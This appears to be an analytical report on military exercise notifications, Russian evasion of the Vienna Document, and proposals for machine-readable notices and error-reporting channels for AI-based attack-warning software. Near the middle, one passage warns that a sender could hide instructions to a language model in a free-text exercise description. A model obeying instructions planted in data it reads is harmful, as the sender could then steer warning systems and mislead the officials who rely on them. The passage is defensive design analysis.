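| Stockholm, 1986 | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | More than 17,000 troops |
| Vienna, 2011 version | 42 days | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces |

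The Stockholm rules also gave each country the right to inspect another's exercises on site, which the Soviet Union accepted only in the last weeks of the talks. Notices follow a fixed form that lists the exercise's name, purpose and commanding headquarters, its start and end dates, and the number of troops, tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters.

The Stockholm rules apply only to activities in the field, so even if they had existed in 1983, NATO would not have had to announce Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise. The flights that brought American soldiers to Europe for Autumn Forge might have counted, because the rules also cover transfers of 13,000 or more troops into Europe for large exercises.

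Snap exercises, which begin without advance notice to the troops involved, are another gap. The Stockholm Document requires governments to announce them only when the troops start moving. This exemption is reasonable, because an army cannot test whether a unit can move at short notice if it announces the test six weeks earlier. But it applies whenever the troops have not been told, even if their commanders have planned an attack. An attacker that kept its soldiers uninformed, as Egypt in 1973 and Russia in 2022 did with most of theirs, could therefore use the exemption until the day of the attack.

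### Russia's record

Russia has often held large snap exercises since early 2013. Anthony counts six in that year and describes the first as the largest in two decades. Another, in February 2014, appears to have put forces in position for the operation in Crimea and hidden the movement of special forces and airborne troops. A snap test of Russia's Northern Fleet that began on 16 March 2015 grew from 38,000 to 80,000 personnel. NATO StratCom COE's *Russian snap exercises in the High North* reports that NATO regarded the increase in such exercises as a breach of the spirit of the Vienna Document. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russia's Snap Exercises Raise Specter of Accidental War* reports that NATO's top commander, General Curtis Scaparrotti, told American senators that some Russian exercises were much larger than announced and others were not announced at all.

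Russia also avoided the duty to invite observers. NATO officials told a War on the Rocks author that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 as below 13,000 troops. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* dates the practice to 2009 or earlier. These accusations come from a rival alliance and its supporters, but few people who watched Russia's large exercises would find them hard to believe.

The rules make it easy to declare low figures. Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, points out that the Vienna Document is written for a single exercise, under a single command, in one country. When an exercise crosses borders, the part in each country may stay below the threshold, sometimes on purpose. This applies to exercises by several NATO members and to joint exercises by Russia and Belarus.

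Governments have proposed more than 100 amendments to the Vienna Document since 2011 but adopted only four minor ones. In 2019, Germany and 33 other countries submitted a package that Russia rejected outright, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Russia suspended its participation in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and made the suspension permanent that March. By early 2023 it had also stopped sending the yearly data on its armed forces, as Arms Control Today reported. Ukraine tried the consultation procedure before the invasion, but Graef found in March 2025 that no government had used it since March 2022.

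Even so, Russia and Belarus offered some openness for their Zapad exercise in September 2025. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*, they reduced it below the Vienna threshold and moved it away from the border, and Belarus still promised to notify other countries and invite observers. Arms Control Today's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* cites a Lithuanian intelligence official's estimate of about 8,000 troops in Belarus, 2,000 of them Russian. Nearly 30,000 Russian troops were there before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Poland held its own exercise that month with more than 30,000 troops.

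The low troop numbers were better evidence of peaceful intent than the invitations, because 2,000 Russian soldiers could not have repeated the 2022 attack from Belarus. But most of Russia's army was fighting in Ukraine, so Moscow may have had few troops to spare and presented the shortage as restraint.

### What Washington and Moscow still owe each other

A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* leaves some details loose. For a submarine launch, the notice may give the launch area only as a quarter of an ocean. Any notice stays valid for four days, and a government that cancels a launch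 need not tell the other.

The other agreement, the 1989 *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, obliges each side to announce one major exercise with heavy bombers per calendar year, 14 days ahead, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's text. The notice must give the exercise's start date, but not its end date or the number of forces taking part. A government that holds more than one such exercise in a year can choose which one to announce.

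New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had already stopped sending data and notifications under it in 2023, and the United States had responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The agreements of 1988 and 1989 have no end date, and either side must give 12 months' written notice to leave.

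Russia's nuclear exercise in May 2026 shows how little the 1988 and 1989 notification agreements between Washington and Moscow require. Defense News' *Russia launches unannounced nuclear exercise including Belarusian launch sites* (2026) reports that the exercise involved nearly 65,000 troops, more than 200 missile launchers, 140 aircraft and 13 submarines, and that Russia gave no public notice before it began on 19 May. Russia's long-range bombers took part, but Moscow could satisfy the 1989 agreement by notifying Washington of its yearly nuclear exercise, normally held in October. The 1988 agreement would have required notice of any long-range missile launches during the May exercise. Both agreements send notices through special government centres, so Washington may have received notice without a public announcement.

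In August 2026, the United States and 40 other countries called on governments to give at least a day's notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles and space rockets. Russia's foreign ministry called the appeal untenable, according to *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT. Russia's rejection of this wider appeal does not mean that it has stopped sending notices to Washington.

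### A notice that did not arrive

Even an honest notice helps only if it reaches the people watching for an attack. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. They saw a large rocket on a path resembling that of a missile from an American submarine and raised the alarm. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though he may have exaggerated. The radars soon showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Analysts disagree about how close Russia came to responding.

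Norway had given the kind of notice that the rules for exercises require of governments, but the Russian government did not pass it on to the radar crew. If the radar's software had included a list of announced launches, the crew would probably have seen the explanation as soon as they detected the rocket.

### What an announcement is worth

Suppose that armies announce 90% of their exercises, and that attackers announce 30% of their build-ups, calling them exercises. If an analyst puts the chance of attack at 10% before checking for a notice, finding one lowers it to about 4%, because a notice is a third as likely before an attack as before an exercise. Finding none raises the chance to about 44%, because a missing notice is seven times as likely before an attack (70% against 10%).

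Under these assumptions, an analyst learns more from silence than from an announcement. The table shows how both effects change when governments behave differently, starting from a 10% chance in each case.

| Exercises announced | Attacks announced as exercises | Chance of attack after an announcement | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 4% | 44% |
| 50% | 30% | 6% | 13% |
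| 90% | 60% | 7% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the 50% row, harmless exercises often begin without advance notice, as they would if armies relied heavily on the snap exemption. An unannounced exercise then hardly raises suspicion. Frequent snap exercises therefore weaken the whole system, even if they are all harmless and legal.

In the last row, attackers announce exercises as often as everyone else, so a notice doesn't help distinguish an exercise from preparations for an attack. Egypt announced its exercise at the Suez Canal in 1973, and Russia announced the exercise in Belarus that preceded the 2022 invasion. Announcing an exercise is easy for an attacker unless the notice contains something that others can check.

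Lost notices also make silence weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose that governments behave as in the first row but that half of all notices fail to reach the warning centre, as Norway's did. The centre would then receive notices of only 45% of exercises and 15% of attacks, and silence would raise the chance of attack to about 15%. An analyst who did not know about the losses would put it at 44%.

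### Notices that software can read

Few people have proposed measures for this problem specifically. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop held by OpenAI and a research lab at Berkeley. The measures it lists include crisis hotlines and sharing AI incident reports, datasets and tests. The workshop focused on general-purpose AI models, so applying its ideas to military exercises is an inference. The other measures below are inferences from older agreements and past mistakes.

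The simplest measure would be to turn the Stockholm form into a data file that lists the exercise area as map coordinates, the start and end dates, the units and the number of vehicles. OSCE members already receive notifications over a shared communications network, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Warning software could compare each file with satellite images. If a garrison that usually holds 120 vehicles held 240 and the notice accounted for 60 of the extra vehicles, the software would flag the other 60.

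Developers would have to decide how much weight the software should give a notice. The table uses the warning system from the earlier example, which flags 95% of attacks and 5% of exercises. It assumes that one build-up in 200 is an attack, that governments announce 90% of exercises and also announce 30% of attack preparations as exercises, and that announced build-ups look the same to the software as unannounced ones. The last row uses a higher threshold, at which the system flags 76% of attacks and 0.5% of exercises.

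| How the software treats announced build-ups | Attacks flagged | Exercises flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like any others | 95% | 5% | 9% |
| Never flags them | 67% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Flags them only above the higher threshold | 89% | 1% | 32% |

Never flagging announced exercises would be a bad rule, because using the higher threshold for everything would produce the same share of false alarms and catch more attacks. Raising the threshold only for announced build-ups does better, since it removes four-fifths of the false alarms and misses few additional attacks. It is also harder to exploit. If attackers learned to announce 90% of their build-ups, software that never flags announced build-ups would catch fewer than 10% of attacks, while software that only raises the threshold for them would still catch 78%.

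A government could also cheat by announcing too much. If it declared 150 vehicles and sent 60 to the exercise, it could add 90 more later without setting off the alarm. The software should therefore also report when an exercise is much smaller than announced. Numbers can also change for innocent reasons, as they did in the 2015 Northern Fleet test, so governments would need to send updates.

Building the software would be fairly cheap. The main risks would be to secrecy, because the file would show a rival where particular units were, and to security, because a warning system would accept data from the state it was watching. The file should contain only numbers, dates and codes. If it allowed free text and a language model read it, the sender could hide instructions to the model in the description of the exercise.

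### Shared records of past exercises

Rivals could also exchange records of past exercises, including the dates, places, units and numbers involved. Developers could use these to measure how often their software mistakes an exercise for an attack. The records would be especially useful for command-post exercises, which leave few traces in satellite images. If developers knew when a headquarters had held one, they could check how their software classified that week's radio traffic.

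Shoker and colleagues suggest sharing datasets and evaluations of AI models. They note that AI companies are often willing to publish safety research because it need not reveal how to make a model more capable. Armies would find sharing data harder, because a full list of exercises shows which units train rarely and how long a division takes to deploy, both of which a rival would want to know.

False records would be worse than none. A model trained on Russia's declared troop numbers would learn that a normal Russian exercise involves fewer than 13,000 people, and it might then raise an alarm whenever satellite images gave an accurate count. A rival planning an attack could cause the opposite error, a missed warning, by labelling earlier build-ups as exercises when it had considered attacking and then changed its mind, as Egypt did in May 1973. The recipient could check the dates and sizes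 against its own images, but not the intentions. NATO could do much of this checking on Russian records with SINBAD's archive of satellite images.

As a smaller first step, each side could send the other a list of ten past exercises that the other had certainly seen, and ask whether its software would have flagged them as attack preparations. The answers would be hard to verify, and an honest one would help the side that asked hide an attack. Still, an answer such as "seven out of ten" might persuade a government to announce its exercises more carefully.

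### End dates and visible limits

The end date is the most useful part of an exercise notice because anyone with a satellite can check whether the exercise ended on time. The European notification forms and the 1991 India–Pakistan agreement both require an end date, but the 1989 agreement on nuclear exercises does not. Software could be used to store every end date and check satellite images of the site once that date passes.

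Exercises sometimes run past their announced end dates, so a short overrun is weaker evidence of an attack than a long one. Suppose that one exercise in five overruns by at least a day, but only one in fifty by at least a week, and that nine attackers in ten keep their troops in place for the whole week. If the chance of attack was 10% on the announced end date, it would rise to about 33% after a day's overrun and 83% after a week's. But a warning that waits for the stronger evidence can come too late. Russia attacked four days after the exercise in Belarus was due to end.

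Governments could give earlier evidence that an exercise is not an attack by leaving out things that an attack needs. An army could keep its bridging equipment and field hospitals at their home garrisons, parked in the open where satellites can count them. Suppose that 80% of armies on exercise would accept such a limit and that 10% of attackers could attack without breaking it before the last moment. Seeing the limit kept would then cut the estimated chance of attack from 10% to about 1.4%, compared with 4% after an announcement. The limit is stronger evidence because an attacker can easily make the same announcement, while leaving its bridges at home would make the attack harder.

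The Vienna Document already limits each state to one exercise with more than 40,000 troops in three years. The Federation of American Scientists describes a scheme in which states would verify each other's nuclear forces by satellite, because none is likely to admit foreign inspectors soon. A similar arrangement could cover exercises. Graef suggests that host states could also show observers live video from small drones, which would give them a fuller view without letting them into sensitive sites.

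Leaving equipment such as bridges out of exercises near a border makes the exercises less useful as training. A division that never practises with its bridges may not be able to use them. Armies also exercise to show that they could fight, and Graef quotes NATO's former commander, Christopher Cavoli, who called the ability to deter "a function of demonstrated readiness". Governments could reduce these problems by practising with the missing equipment far from the border.

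An attacker would also try to get around the limit. It could park old or dummy equipment in the garrison and send the working bridges at night. It could also leave equipment behind after an exercise, as Russia did in the spring of 2021, so the limit should cover equipment that stays as well as equipment that arrives.

### Pauses before visible moves

Two warning systems can trigger each other's alarms when each reacts to the other side's precautions, as in the example of Red and Blue. Governments could agree not to make any visible military move in response to an automated warning until a person had reviewed it and a set time, perhaps six hours, had passed. During the pause, officers could call the other government and check whether their own side had caused the rival's behaviour.

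The value of a pause depends on how often the warnings are right. If 9% are, then out of 100 warnings the pause would delay nine necessary responses and give officers time to reconsider 91 unnecessary ones. If they stopped half of the unnecessary responses, the pause would be worthwhile as long as delaying a necessary response did less than about five times as much harm as making an unnecessary one. That seems likely for distant rivals with days of warning, but it may not be true for Taiwan, where an attack might begin within hours.

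An attacker would also learn from the agreement how long it could count on the other side to wait. Governments could limit this danger by exempting from the pause any measures that a rival cannot see, and by ending it as soon as they received independent evidence of an attack, such as intercepted orders.

A promise to limit automated military responses would be hard to verify. If Chinese ships sailed an hour after an American exercise began, Washington could not tell whether software had sent them or an admiral had ordered the move the week before. A promise about the moves themselves would be easier to check. For example, two governments could agree not to move mobile missiles out of their bases during the first twelve hours of an exercise that the other had announced. A satellite could detect a violation, whatever had caused it.

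### A channel for reporting AI errors

A government whose software has made a dangerous mistake may want to say so quickly. According to a summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians working on nuclear disarmament, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or if an unexplained incident created a risk of nuclear war. That agreement is a precedent, and it could already cover some errors by AI in nuclear warning, but not a false report about an ordinary exercise.

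Shoker and colleagues' proposals for hotlines and incident sharing would fill part of the gap, and Shen Yi of Fudan University called for similar mechanisms after the false American report about the Chinese ship. The most urgent message would briefly state that a warning had been wrong, which forces had moved because of it and when they would return. The centres that handle missile notices could carry it between Washington and Moscow. A slower exchange could then describe the cause, so that the other side could check its own software for the same fault.

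American forces called off the boarding of the ship before China had anything to respond to. The United States would have had little reason to report the error and some reason to hide it, since reporting it would have revealed the planned operation and a weakness in its intelligence. The channel for reporting such errors would be most useful when the rival had already seen something, such as aircraft taking off.

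A government could also blame an AI error for something it had done on purpose, such as sending aircraft towards a border to test the defences. Suppose 30% of alarming moves are errors and governments report all of them. If they also claimed that half of their deliberate moves were errors, about 46% of all claims of error would be true. If they did so for only one deliberate move in ten, about 81% would be. A claim is more believable when the aircraft turn back at once, and less so when it is the government's third that year.

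The workshop also proposed marking AI-generated content so that readers can trace its origin. If such a mark had stayed on the report about the ship, officers would have known earlier that a chatbot had helped to write it. Armed forces could require such marks inside their own systems without negotiating with anyone.

### Diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

Russia offered to keep observing New START's main limits informally after the treaty ended. The United States did not reply before the deadline and said it wanted a better treaty (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were holding no talks on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday"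 (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

In November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The same words appear in the opening lines of the 1988 and 1989 agreements, in which the two governments also promised notices with dates and deadlines. Committing China to similar notices would be a larger step than repeating the statement.

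China has so far linked such talks to other disputes. In 2024 it suspended talks with the United States on nuclear stability because of American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2026 its foreign ministry said China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations for the time being, because its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian ones. That objection hardly applies to notices of exercises, which don't limit anyone's weapons.

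Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI found in June 2025 that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said something similar. These pledges do not cover the earlier steps that matter most when an exercise could be misread, such as an alert that leads an officer to disperse aircraft.

In January 2025, Spain planned an OSCE discussion about the responsible military use of new technologies. Russia objected that the subject belonged in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. But software that warns of an attack does not obviously count as a weapon, so if governments accepted Russia's argument, neither forum would be likely to discuss it. Graef suggests that the OSCE could instead approach the subject by discussing how new technology can help monitor agreements. Software that reads exercise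 notices would do something close to this.

Other efforts address military AI more broadly. The United States issued a political declaration on its responsible use in 2023, and an international summit in 2024 produced a "Blueprint for Action". That December, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI and asked governments for their views. None of these requires a country to announce an exercise or report an error.

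Washington and Moscow could begin without a new treaty, because the 1988 and 1989 agreements both provide for consultations on amendments. They could add end dates, a second exercise each year or a standard data format to the notices they are already required to exchange.
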